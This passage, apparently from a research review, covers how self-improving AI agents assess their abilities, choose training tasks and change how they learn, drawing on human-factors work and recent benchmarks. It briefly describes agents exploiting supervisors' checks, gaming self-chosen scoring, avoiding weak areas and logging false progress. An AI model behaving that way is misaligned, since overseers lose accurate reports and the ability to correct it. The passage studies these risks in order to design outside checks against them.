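| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal of information and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
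| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Read literally, the list implies that designers should automate everything in the right-hand column and leave the rest to people, but Fitts and his colleagues cautioned that they couldn't foresee what future machines would do. Much of the left-hand column is now out of date, since AI systems recognise patterns, recall vast amounts of information and reason inductively. Critics also complained that the list leaves out cost, safety, fatigue, learning and how tasks depend on one another. De Winter and Dodou defend it as a simple theory of why people automate things, which is mostly to improve performance, and say that a theory need not capture every variable.

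Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split a function into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) still draws on this scheme in discussing how people and AI should divide scientific work.

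The stages fit self-improvement well. When an agent has a new version, for example, a script can run the tests, the agent can analyse the failures and recommend keeping or rejecting the version, and a person can decide whether it goes live.

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, rejected this approach. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They argued that automating part of a person's work always changes the rest of it, and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. They concluded that designers should ask how to make people and machines work well together, rather than which of them should do what.

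The history of automation supports this objection. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating industrial processes can expand the problems with human operators instead of removing them. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, summarise her reasoning that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to operators. The operators must also monitor a machine that was meant to be more reliable than they are, and they need considerable skill to notice when it goes wrong. Hollnagel and Dekker also describe a study of operating rooms with a new system for monitoring patients. Before each operation, staff had to connect, label and zero the sensors and rearrange the display so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They came to call the rearranged display the "normal" screen.

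Something similar could happen when an agent takes over the choice of training tasks. The engineers who used to write the curriculum now have to review the agent's choices. If they stop writing tasks themselves, they may lose their sense of which tasks are useful and become worse reviewers. *Requirements for Effective Function Allocation*, a critical review, adds that dividing up work creates new work of coordination, and that each party must be able to handle all its functions together. A person who can carefully review one proposed change may be unable to review a hundred a day. The designer should include these burdens in the count of human decisions and measure them after the function has moved, since the old workload is a poor guide to the new one.

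Despite this objection, designers have to allocate functions. Someone has to write the improvement loop, and that code determines what makes each decision. Dekker and Woods give good reasons to test the whole arrangement instead of comparing strengths on a list, but a designer who takes their advice still has to choose which arrangements to test.

Other parts of the older research transfer less well. Fitts compared people with machines, but the choice in a self-improving system is often between two pieces of software, a fixed rule and an agent. Concerns about human workload and skill then apply only to the people who supervise them. Unlike an ordinary autopilot, a self-improving agent changes through the decisions it makes, so assigning it a function can outdate an earlier comparison of its strengths with those of a rule. It may also learn to exploit the checks that people use to supervise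 it.

Designers of self-improving systems can also run experiments that would be impossible with an air traffic controller. They can copy an agent, assign a function to the agent in one copy and to a rule in the other, and run both many times from the same starting point. These runs can reveal many side effects of moving a function within the software, but the effects on the engineers who review the agent's work are as hard to predict as they were for pilots and plant operators.

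## Assessing the model's abilities and choosing what it learns next

Choosing useful practice for an agent requires knowing what it can already do. When the agent assesses itself, its mistakes affect what it chooses to practise. If it wrongly rates its geometry as strong, it will practise something else, and its geometry will stay weak.

### Calibration and the Brier score

An agent can express what it knows about its abilities by estimating its chance of success before each task. It is well calibrated if these estimates match its results, for example if it solves about 70% of the tasks to which it gave a 70% chance. But an agent that solves half of all tasks can be perfectly calibrated by answering "50%" every time. To choose between tasks, it also needs discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to the tasks it goes on to solve than to those it fails.

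The Brier score reflects both. For each task, *f* is the stated probability and *o* is the outcome, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The Brier score is the average of (*f* − *o*)² over all tasks, so 0 is perfect and lower is better.

Suppose an agent solves four of five easy tasks and one of five hard ones. Three sets of predictions would score as follows.

| Predictions | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Brier score |
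|---|---|---|---|
| The same for every task | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Calibrated and discriminating | 80% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Overconfident | 95% | 75% | 0.32 |

In the middle row, each solved easy task contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the failed one contributes (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, for an average of 0.16. The hard tasks also average 0.16. The overconfident agent ranks the two groups correctly but still scores worse than an agent that can't tell them apart.

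Exaggeration doesn't pay under this score. If the true chance of success is *p*, the expected score for a prediction *f* is

(*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The left-hand term is zero only when *f* equals *p*. The other term comes from luck and remains even when the agent estimates its chances exactly.

### How well models predict their own success

The best-known early work on this question is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022). In one experiment, they sampled 30 answers to each question and trained a model to predict, from the question alone, how likely it was to answer correctly. They called this prediction P(IK), for "probability that I know". The model predicted well on the kind of question it had trained on. This ability partly carried over to other kinds, but the predictions were less well calibrated there. Later writers have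 cited the paper both as evidence that models know their limits and as evidence that they don't, and it partly supports both readings.

Long tasks are harder to predict than factual questions, because success depends on many steps that haven't happened yet. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. They then asked a second agent, running on the same model, how likely the attempt was to succeed. After reading the finished code, the agents gave these average predictions:

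| Model | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Seeing the code didn't clearly improve the models' predictions. All three models separated successes from failures slightly better before any code existed than after reading it, though with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. In one case, an agent that had seen only the task gave a 45% chance of success and correctly named the main risk. An agent that saw the completed code gave 82%, and the code failed. Asking several models wouldn't have solved the problem either. In 87% of cases, the three models agreed before the work began on whether it would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

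Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, it lowered confidence almost equally on successes and failures, so the agent got no better at telling them apart.

Some models learn from their own failures. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming contracts. A model earned $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure, and it could decline any contract. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the contracts it could complete would average 50 cents per contract offered.

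By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting roughly the right share, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many. But Sonnet didn't get better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, so it had learned to be cautious in general without learning which tasks it was likely to fail. Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, so the mistakes came mostly from those estimates. In the MIRROR experiment, by contrast, models barely changed their decisions when Wang gave them better information about their abilities.

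Those models are a year or more old, but tests from late 2026 still show overconfidence. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models predicted their success on command-line tasks before starting them. On one set of tasks, the average prediction exceeded the actual success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, the best-calibrated model, and by 38 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set, every model lowered its predictions, but by less than its success rate fell.

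Robots need to track their progress as well as predict the result. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on household tasks in a simulator that sometimes made an action fail or undid something the agent had achieved. The models got better at forecasting the final outcome as they went along, but they increasingly overestimated how much they had done. They often reported progress when nothing had changed and missed steps that had been undone. This would be a serious fault in a self-improving agent, because a log full of false progress would lead it to move on too early. The models' confidence still partly indicated which of their judgments were right, so it could help people decide which reports to check.

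On factual questions, a model can simply decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from a firm that compares AI models, covers facts from a broad range of subjects. Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate shows how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. It varied widely among leading models in autumn 2026. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. A few weeks earlier, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

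A low rate can come from declining to answer as much as from self-knowledge. A model that declined every question would score 0%, and the small model LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest rates, at 8%. Carbon guesses more often than Argon, but its share of correct answers is 10 percentage points higher. The rate also depends on the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon scored 15% on an earlier version of the test, before the firm removed questions that had become too easy.

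Even so, developers seem able to change this behaviour quickly. On the earlier version, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Guessing is a danger for self-improvement because an agent that answers confidently when it doesn't know something may never add that gap to its list of things to learn.

### Letting the agent predict and the training process score

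An agent's predictions can be useful even when they are wrong, provided that something outside the agent measures the error. The work can be split as follows:

1. The training process draws tasks from the whole domain, including tasks the agent wouldn't have picked.
2. The agent states its chance of success on each task, and the process stores the prediction where the agent can't edit it.
3. The agent attempts the tasks, and an outside check marks the results.
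4. The process calculates a Brier score for each subject and compares it with the score from always predicting the agent's past success rate in that subject.
5. Where the agent does better than its past average, the process uses its predictions to help choose tasks. Elsewhere, it uses the average.

The comparison in step 4 is harder to pass than it looks. Always predicting a success rate of *s* gives a Brier score of *s*(1 − *s*) if the rate holds, and lower scores are better. For the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested, this score would be 0.23 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.17 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.20 for Claude Opus 4.5. The models' own best scores with any prompt were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26, respectively. Using each model's past success rate as the prediction for every task would therefore have been more accurate, although it wouldn't have shown which tasks were harder.

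The process can also correct the agent's confidence estimates. If the agent succeeds on only 40% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance of success, the process can treat "80%" as 40%. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling, a standard method for this, to GPT-5.2-Codex's predictions about finished code, and reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual success from 0.42 to 0.01. But this correction doesn't change how the tasks rank by estimated chance of success, so it can't help an agent that doesn't know which tasks are harder. It also needs updating as the agent improves.

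Another option is to train the agent to predict better. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues (2025) had models state their confidence along with each answer, and subtracted a Brier penalty from the correctness reward. This improved calibration substantially without reducing accuracy.

An agent that picks the tasks on which it is scored can get a good Brier score without getting better at predicting its own results. It can choose tasks that it will almost certainly pass or fail, since *p*(1 − *p*) is then close to zero. Such tasks make poor practice, so rewarding the agent for its score would lead it to choose worse exercises. The training process should therefore draw the tasks in step 1, even if the agent chooses what it practises the rest of the time.

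### Why rules favour tasks solved about half the time

The case for practising tasks of medium difficulty is that, in widely used reinforcement learning methods such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model learns only from differences in reward between attempts at the same task. The model attempts each task several times, and the training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. It makes the attempts that beat the average more likely in future and the others less likely. Suppose that an attempt earns a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If all the attempts pass, or all of them fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task.

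If the model passes a task with probability *p*, the variance of its reward is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is 0.5. The chance that eight independent attempts all get the same result is *p*⁸ + (1 − *p*)⁸.

| Chance of passing, *p* | Variance, *p*(1 − *p*) | Chance that eight attempts all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 43.0% |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 92.3% |

When a model passes a task either 99% or 1% of the time, more than nine in ten groups of eight attempts at it are wasted.

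Tasks don't need to match the target pass rate exactly. At a pass rate of 20% or 80%, the variance is still 0.16 and only 17% of groups produce no update, so an agent could misjudge its chances by 20 or 30 points and still pick useful tasks. Larger errors do matter. If Qwen3.5-9B chose tasks that it rated at 50%, and its 38-point overconfidence applied to them in full, its real pass rate would be 12% and about 36% of its groups would produce no update.

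The arithmetic identifies tasks that produce a training signal, but some of those tasks teach the model nothing useful. For example, a model asked to predict coin flips would be right about half the time however long it trained, and would learn nothing. A rule can track whether the pass rate on similar tasks rises with practice, and drop the tasks where it doesn't.

### Fixed pools and outside rules

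The simplest source of tasks is a fixed pool of problems and answers that people collect in advance. The answers are as reliable as the people who wrote them, and two runs on the same pool are easy to compare. But as the agent improves, more of the pool moves towards the bottom row of the table.

An outside rule makes the same pool of tasks more useful for training by choosing which tasks to use and when. *DAPO* (Yu et al., 2025) tested the simplest form of this idea. Its training process discarded every problem on which the model's attempts all passed or all failed, and kept sampling until it had a full batch of problems with mixed results. Adding this rule, the last in a series of changes to the training method, raised the model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 42% to 50%. Other rules work with much larger pools. Liu and van der Schaar describe systems that generate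 tasks by varying a set of parameters, then sample those with high estimated regret, which is the gap between the agent's result and the best possible result.

The rule in *DAPO* counts passes directly, so the agent doesn't need to assess itself. But the agent has to attempt every candidate task several times, including the ones the rule discards, and this could become impractical when tasks take hours. Even a mediocre self-assessment may help in that case. The agent can use a little compute to predict its chances on a thousand tasks, then attempt only the most promising hundred to measure its pass rate on each. Errors in the predictions would waste some computing time, but the training tasks would still be selected by measured pass rate.

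A selection rule can only choose tasks that are already in its pool, so if the pool lacks a kind of problem the agent needs, someone has to add it.

### Voyager and tasks that the agent proposes

Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent built by Guanzhi Wang and colleagues (2023), was an influential early example of an agent proposing its own tasks. It prompted GPT-4 with its surroundings, its inventory, and the tasks it had completed or failed. GPT-4 then suggested a next task that was new but not too difficult. If the agent had a fishing rod and was near a river, for example, GPT-4 might suggest catching a fish.

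Wang and his colleagues replaced this curriculum with two others while keeping the rest of the agent unchanged. When the tasks came in random order, the agent discovered 93% fewer kinds of item, because it often met tasks that depended on tools or materials it didn't yet have. A curriculum the researchers wrote by hand, using expert knowledge of the game, also led to fewer discoveries than GPT-4's suggestions.

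The 93% figure mainly shows that order matters in Minecraft, where a player needs a wooden pickaxe before a stone one. The expert curriculum is the better comparison, but GPT-4 chose tasks using information about the agent's situation, which the written curriculum didn't take into account. A rule that chose tasks based on the agent's possessions might have closed some of the gap. GPT-4's training data also included a great deal about Minecraft, an advantage that an agent in an unfamiliar domain wouldn't have.

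An agent that invents its own tasks also needs a way to tell whether it has completed them. Voyager used a separate copy of GPT-4 for this, and removing it cut the number of items discovered by 73%. Checking is fairly easy in Minecraft because the agent can look at what it is carrying.

### Training a proposer against a solver

Since 2025, researchers have used self-play to invent training tasks. One copy of a model, the proposer, writes tasks, and another copy, the solver, attempts them. Training rewards the solver for correct answers and the proposer for tasks of suitable difficulty. As the solver improves, old tasks become too easy and the proposer has to write harder ones. The method works without human-written tasks but requires a way to check the answers.

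*Absolute Zero*, by Andrew Zhao and colleagues (2025), trains a single model to both propose and solve programming tasks. The model writes a short program and an input, and a Python code runner executes them to find the output. The model then has to work out the missing part: the output from the program and input, an input that would produce a given output, or the program from several examples. The code runner rejects proposals that crash or give different results when rerun, and it checks the model's answers. This training raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score across programming and mathematics tests from 40.2% to 50.4%.

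The proposer in *Absolute Zero* receives a reward of 1 minus the solver's average success rate, or 0 if the solver never succeeds. A task that the solver passes once in eight attempts earns the proposer 0.875, while one that it passes four times earns 0.5. Unlike the rule of aiming for a 50% success rate, this reward favors tasks that are nearly impossible for the solver, where the solver's own reward varies less than it would at 50%.

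*R-Zero*, by Chengsong Huang and colleagues (2025), extends self-play to mathematics questions written in ordinary language. Because no code runner can check these, the solver answers each question ten times and the most common answer counts as correct. The proposer gets the highest reward when half of the solver's answers match the most common one. Over several rounds, the average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter model rose by about 6.5 points.

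But majority votes are least reliable on the questions that earn the proposer the highest reward. If nine out of ten answers agree, the shared answer is probably right. If only five agree, it may well be wrong, and the solver then trains on a mistake. Huang and colleagues checked the majority answers against those of a stronger model and found that their accuracy fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. The solver's scores were still rising at that point, but it can't keep improving indefinitely if the answers it trains on become less accurate as the questions get harder.

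Later systems tried to strengthen the check or the proposer's incentive:

- **Agent0**, by Peng Xia and colleagues (2025), keeps the majority vote but lets the solver run code while it works, and rewards the proposer for questions that call for this. An 8-billion-parameter model improved by 18% on mathematics and 24% on general reasoning, relative to where it started.
- **SPICE**, by Bo Liu and colleagues (2025), has the proposer read a document and write a question whose answer is in it. The solver has to answer without seeing the document, so the answer comes from a source outside the model.
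- **Self-play SWE-RL**, by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues (2025), has one model insert bugs into real software and then learn to repair them. Software tests decide whether a repair works. The model gained 10.4 points on a standard set of real programming problems, and did better than a model trained on problems that people had described.
- **SOAR**, which Sundaram and colleagues describe in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (2026), pays the proposer only when practice on its questions makes the solver better at a separate set of hard problems with known answers.

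Rewarding a proposer for difficult questions has a weakness, because the solver may learn nothing from a hard question. SOAR instead rewards the proposer for the solver's measured improvement. Sundaram and colleagues tested it on mathematics problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts, which a rule based on pass rates would have discarded. Practising the proposer's questions helped the model start to solve some of the failed problems. Rewarding improvement also worked better than rewarding difficulty, which tended to make training unstable. However, each reward requires a round of training for the solver.

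| System | What checks the solver's answers | What the proposer earns reward for |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | A program that runs the code | Tasks that the solver passes rarely, but not never |
| R-Zero | Majority vote among the solver's own answers | Questions that split the solver's answers evenly |
| Agent0 | Majority vote, with code to help the solver | Questions that split the answers and call for code |
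| SPICE | An answer taken from a document | Questions that the solver passes about half the time |
| Self-play SWE-RL | Software tests | Bugs that the solver fixes rarely, but not never |
| SOAR | The proposer's own answers | The solver's improvement on real problems |

The systems used different models and tests, so their gains can't be ranked. The gains do suggest that an agent can take over writing exercises when something outside it can check the results, as in programming. When the only check is the model's agreement with itself, the evidence suggests that the model can improve for a few rounds but will probably run into problems later.

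### How task choice goes wrong

The most common failure is a curriculum that fills up with tasks the agent always passes or always fails. The clearest sign is the share of tasks on which all attempts pass or all fail, which any training process can log without extra work. If that share rises from round to round, the tasks have stopped matching the agent's ability. Pass rates alone can't identify tasks that are impossible because of a mistake, such as a missing condition or a wrong answer in the key, so people or a stronger model need to look at a sample of the failures.

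Badly written questions are harder to spot when the solver's own votes decide which answer is correct. An ambiguous question with two reasonable readings may split the solver's answers evenly, which earns the proposer its full reward. The warning sign is a growing gap between the solver's success as judged by its own votes and its success on problems with known answers.

Tasks can become less varied even when each one is valid and of the right difficulty. Once a proposer finds a type of question that earns a high reward, it can keep earning it by producing the same question with different numbers. *R-Zero* lowers the reward for questions that closely resemble others in the same batch. That may not stop repetition from one batch to the next, so designers should also group tasks by the skills they require and count how many groups appear in each round. That count can start to fall well before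 test scores stop rising.

An agent may also avoid its weak areas. Barkan and colleagues rewarded models for declining contracts they were likely to fail, which makes sense when failure costs money. The same habit would be harmful in practice sessions, because the tasks an agent might fail include those it could learn the most from. An agent can carry the habit into practice if its training has taught it that failure is bad and abstaining is safe. An overconfident agent also neglects its weak areas, because it sees no reason to practise a subject it believes it has mastered.

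To detect avoidance, a designer can compare the subjects the agent practises with the subjects in which it fails an outside test. If geometry accounts for 30% of its errors but only 2% of its practice, the agent is either avoiding geometry or doesn't know that it is weak there. The designer can tell which by checking the predictions the agent logged before the test. If it predicted that it would do badly in geometry, it knew about the weakness and avoided the subject, so the reward for choosing tasks needs to change. If it predicted that it would do well, its self-assessment is wrong, and the training process should assign geometry tasks itself until the predictions improve.

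## Choosing how the model learns

Once an agent has a task to practise, something has to turn its experience into a lasting change. This involves at least four choices:

- **Where to store the lesson.** It can go into the weights or the scaffold.
- **What to write.** The training data or note can be the raw experience, a summary of it, or new text that the agent derives from it.
- **Which update rule to apply.** The rule determines how far, and in which direction, each example moves the weights.
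- **How much to explore.** An agent that always takes its best-known approach gathers little new experience. A common remedy is to raise the model's sampling temperature, which makes it produce unlikely answers more often.

In 2025, Liu and van der Schaar called choosing how to learn one of the most underdeveloped aspects of intrinsic metacognition. They saw few systems, if any, that changed how they learned as conditions changed. Most used one learning mechanism for every task, although finetuning suits core reasoning and memory suits facts and reusable tools.

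### SEAL: a model that writes its own training data

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to write "self-edits". A self-edit is text that the model generates to control its own finetuning, and it can contain training data, training settings or both. Their method, SEAL, has an inner loop that applies self-edits and an outer loop that teaches the model to write better ones. In an experiment on learning facts, each round ran as follows:

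1. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, reads a short passage and writes five alternative lists of its implications.
2. The inner loop finetunes a fresh copy of the model on each list. To save computing power, it trains only a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter.
3. Each updated copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Its accuracy is the reward for that list.
4. The inner loop trains and tests each list three times, to average out luck, and the outer loop keeps the best list for each of 50 passages.
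5. The outer loop finetunes the original model on those 50 lists, so that it writes similar ones in future.

The outer loop therefore teaches the model how to write study notes, while the facts stay in the temporary copies. The loop is a simple form of reinforcement learning that trains the model to imitate only its successful attempts. Zweiger and colleagues also tried GRPO, but found the training unstable.

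After two rounds, they tested the model on new passages, both one at a time and 200 together.

| What the model trained on | Accuracy, one passage | Accuracy, 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own implications, before outer-loop training | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and implications by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

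The model learned to write slightly better training data for itself than GPT-4.1, a much larger model, wrote for it. But with 200 passages, simply writing implications improved results by 8.8 points over the raw text, and learning to write better ones added only 2.8 points. A designer could therefore get most of the improvement from a fixed prompt.

A second experiment let a 1-billion-parameter model choose training settings for visual puzzles. The model picked from a menu how to vary the example puzzles, such as by rotating or resizing them, and which part of the text to train on. It also set the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. After outer-loop training, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct answer, up from 20% before. A single configuration that people tuned by hand solved every puzzle.

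That comparison favours the handmade configuration, because the researchers had kept only puzzles that a well-tuned configuration could solve. It also used just eight test puzzles. Even so, the experiment gives no evidence that choosing settings for each puzzle works better than one good rule.

SEAL also needs a lot of compute. Checking an ordinary answer against a key requires almost none, but scoring a self-edit means finetuning and testing a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. One round of the factual experiment needed 50 × 5 × 3 = 750 of these updates, which took about six hours on two H100s (high-end AI chips).

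The researchers still made many of the decisions. They had the model update its weights after every passage, asked it for the passage's implications, and supplied the questions that determined the reward. In the factual experiment, they also chose all the training settings. They gave the model the passage but no record of what it had already learned or how earlier updates had gone, so it had no basis for deciding whether a passage was worth learning.

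Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could also write the reward questions, which would let it learn from text that comes without questions. That would remove SEAL's independent check, because a model that misunderstood a passage could repeat its mistake in both the notes and the questions.

### Forgetting under repeated updates

Zweiger and colleagues also tested what happens when one update follows another. They applied eight self-edits in a row and retested the model on all the earlier passages after each one. Accuracy on those passages gradually declined but didn't collapse. SEAL's reward didn't discourage forgetting. Jyothish Pari, who co-developed SEAL, told VentureBeat that companies should be selective about what they permanently integrate into a model. Facts that change can stay in an external memory.

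Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, built on SEAL by making forgetting part of the reward. Their model, SCoL, chooses which of its own layers to update for each passage. The reward is

*r* = *u* − λ*f*,

where *u* is accuracy on questions about the new passage, *f* is the average drop in accuracy on earlier passages, and λ sets how much forgetting counts. If λ is 1, an update that gets 60% of the new questions right but costs 20 points on the old ones earns 0.4.

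In training, the model proposes ten sets of layers to update for each passage, and the process tries them all and keeps the best update. The updated model then chooses layers for the next passage, so a bad update can also make later choices worse. SCoL learned more and forgot less than ordinary finetuning on one passage after another. It tended to pick layers where small changes have a large effect on the model's predictions. The model chose only which layers to update, because the researchers fixed the learning rate and the other settings.

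Models can also help preserve their old skills. Developers often no longer have the old training data they would need to mix in with the new. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that a model can generate a good substitute itself, although most of the experiments used very small models, with up to 46 million parameters. In *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients*, Cho, Chunara and Cha (2026) had a frozen copy of the model write new inputs and record its answers to them. Their method used these examples to shrink any update that conflicted with the old behaviour, which preserved more of that behaviour than training on the same examples did. The protection was stronger in larger models.

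In *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), the model also helps choose which skills to rehearse. According to the paper, overall accuracy can hide forgetting. For example, if nine skills each improve by 5 points and a tenth falls by 40, the average still rises by half a point. The training process should therefore score each skill separately.

### Learning through memory

Models don't automatically write useful notes. In *From Player to Master* (2026), prompting a model to update an agent's memory didn't improve the agent's performance on a test of continual learning, but updates from a model trained for this with reinforcement learning did. Accurate notes weren't always enough. In one game, a correct description of the opponent's strategy raised the player's score from 0.43 to 0.75, while human-written advice on how to beat that strategy raised it to 1.00.

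Some agents now control part of this process. An agent using *AdaMEM* (2026) can stop mid-task to request a new strategy from its memory, for instance after repeated failures. *SelfMem* (2026) lets a model revise its general approach to storing and finding information. The model can write test questions for its own memory, but it doesn't see the held-out questions that determine its final score.

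The boundary between memory and finetuning is also becoming less clear. *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) describes an agent that stores what happens during a task as a series of small weight updates. But in all these systems, the designers decided in advance whether lessons would go into text or weights.

### DiscoRL: a learning rule that nobody wrote

SEAL and SCoL leave the update rule alone. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind published a method in *Nature* for learning the rule itself. A reinforcement learning agent normally improves by following a loss function, a formula that people write to define what counts as an error. DiscoRL replaces the formula with a neural network, called the meta-network, and trains it as follows:

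1. The meta-network starts with random weights, so the first learning rule is useless.
2. A large population of agents plays different games, and every agent learns by the same rule.
3. The training process measures how well the agents do and calculates which small changes to the meta-network would have made them do better.
4. It makes those changes, and the cycle repeats.

The agents also make extra predictions whose meaning nobody defined in advance. Some of these came to anticipate important events, such as large rewards.

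Oh and colleagues trained one rule on 57 Atari games and another, Disco103, on a wider range of environments. The rules matched or outperformed the best human-designed ones on several benchmarks, including games they had not been trained on. They also improved when the training games were more numerous and varied.

In DiscoRL, the choice of update rule is entirely extrinsic, because no agent in the population chose how it learned. Nobody wrote the rule by hand, though, and it kept changing throughout discovery in response to the agents' results. DiscoRL therefore shows that a training process can improve a mechanism outside the agent without giving the agent control of it.

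The approach has drawbacks. People can read a formula, but *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) describes Disco103's workings as an uninspected black box. The rule's internal state reflects an agent's learning history, and Luo proposes freezing or transplanting that state to see when it helps. People also still supplied the games. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) tried 16 randomly generated environments instead, but it remains unclear whether longer training on them could produce a competitive rule.

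Language models can search for update rules too. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), the rules are programs, which are easier to inspect than a neural network. The rest of the training setup stays fixed.

### TasteVal: choosing experiments

When nobody knows which method will work, choosing one requires experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models do this on eight AI research tasks, in areas such as finetuning and selecting training data. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed agent running Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and ran the code. This kept coding skill from affecting the comparison.

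Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing time on one H100. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent, and took the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. The main measure was the compute multiplier:

computing time the expert needed to reach a score / time the model needed to reach it.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, equivalent to reaching the expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the advantage is fairly clear but its size is uncertain. An Opus attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months.

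The tasks gave models an unusually clear measure of progress. In four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method, and the multiplier of the older Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be chance, given so few tasks, and the experts had worked with the scoring method. But a model directing its own learning in a new domain would often face this harder problem of working out for itself whether an experiment succeeded.

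Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a fundamentally new component. The experts' submissions had none either, so this result reflects what the tasks required more than a weakness of the models.

TasteVal assigned every model its research problem, so it didn't test whether models can choose good problems. Anthropic's TASTE test is relevant to that skill because models have to predict which AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Experts were right 77% of the time, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, did only slightly better than chance. Opus 5.5 wasn't among the models tested, and experts' preferences may not match how research turns out.

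In TasteVal, Opus 5.5 ran experiments on other models while its own weights stayed the same, so it did not direct its own learning either. For the models it trained, Opus was part of an extrinsic training process. The result shows that an agent can make good decisions about how a model should learn. An agent needs this ability to direct its own learning, but the result does not show that it can do so.

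### AI4AI-Bench: rewriting training algorithms

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) let agents change the training algorithm, not just the choice of experiment. Each agent received the code of a research project and had four hours to improve the project's training algorithm, using a quick test to check its ideas. The benchmark then ran the new code from scratch for up to 12 hours, and a fixed evaluator that the agent couldn't access scored the result.

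The ten projects used different measures, so Chi and colleagues converted the results to one scale. A score of 0.1 means the agent matched the original algorithm, and a score of 1 means it got the best result the project's measure allows. The average was 0.166, and the best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 of 290 attempts, the agent produced something worse than the original or nothing usable.

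These figures make the agents look weaker than they were, because a score of 1 is often impossible. On one task, a perfect score would require a language model to predict every word of a text with certainty. Of the 263 submissions that Chi and colleagues could classify, 141 changed only settings such as training length or learning rate. The other 122 changed what the model learned from or how it learned, and they averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Stronger agents made such changes more often, so the gap doesn't show how much the changes themselves helped.

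Some of the changes were drastic. One project used reinforcement learning to teach a model Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and the model solved 17% of the test puzzles when trained with the original algorithm. The best submissions instead generated puzzles, labelled every step with the best move and trained the model to imitate the solutions, which raised the rate to 100%. This worked because a program can solve Sokoban puzzles, but many domains have no such solver.

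Agents set to higher reasoning effort changed the learning method more often. The share of submissions that did so rose from 8% at the lowest setting to 64% at the highest, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. A cautious agent may therefore be able to change how a model learns but not do so. As in TasteVal, however, the agents were improving other models, and nothing they learned carried over into their own next versions.

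### How much has changed since 2025

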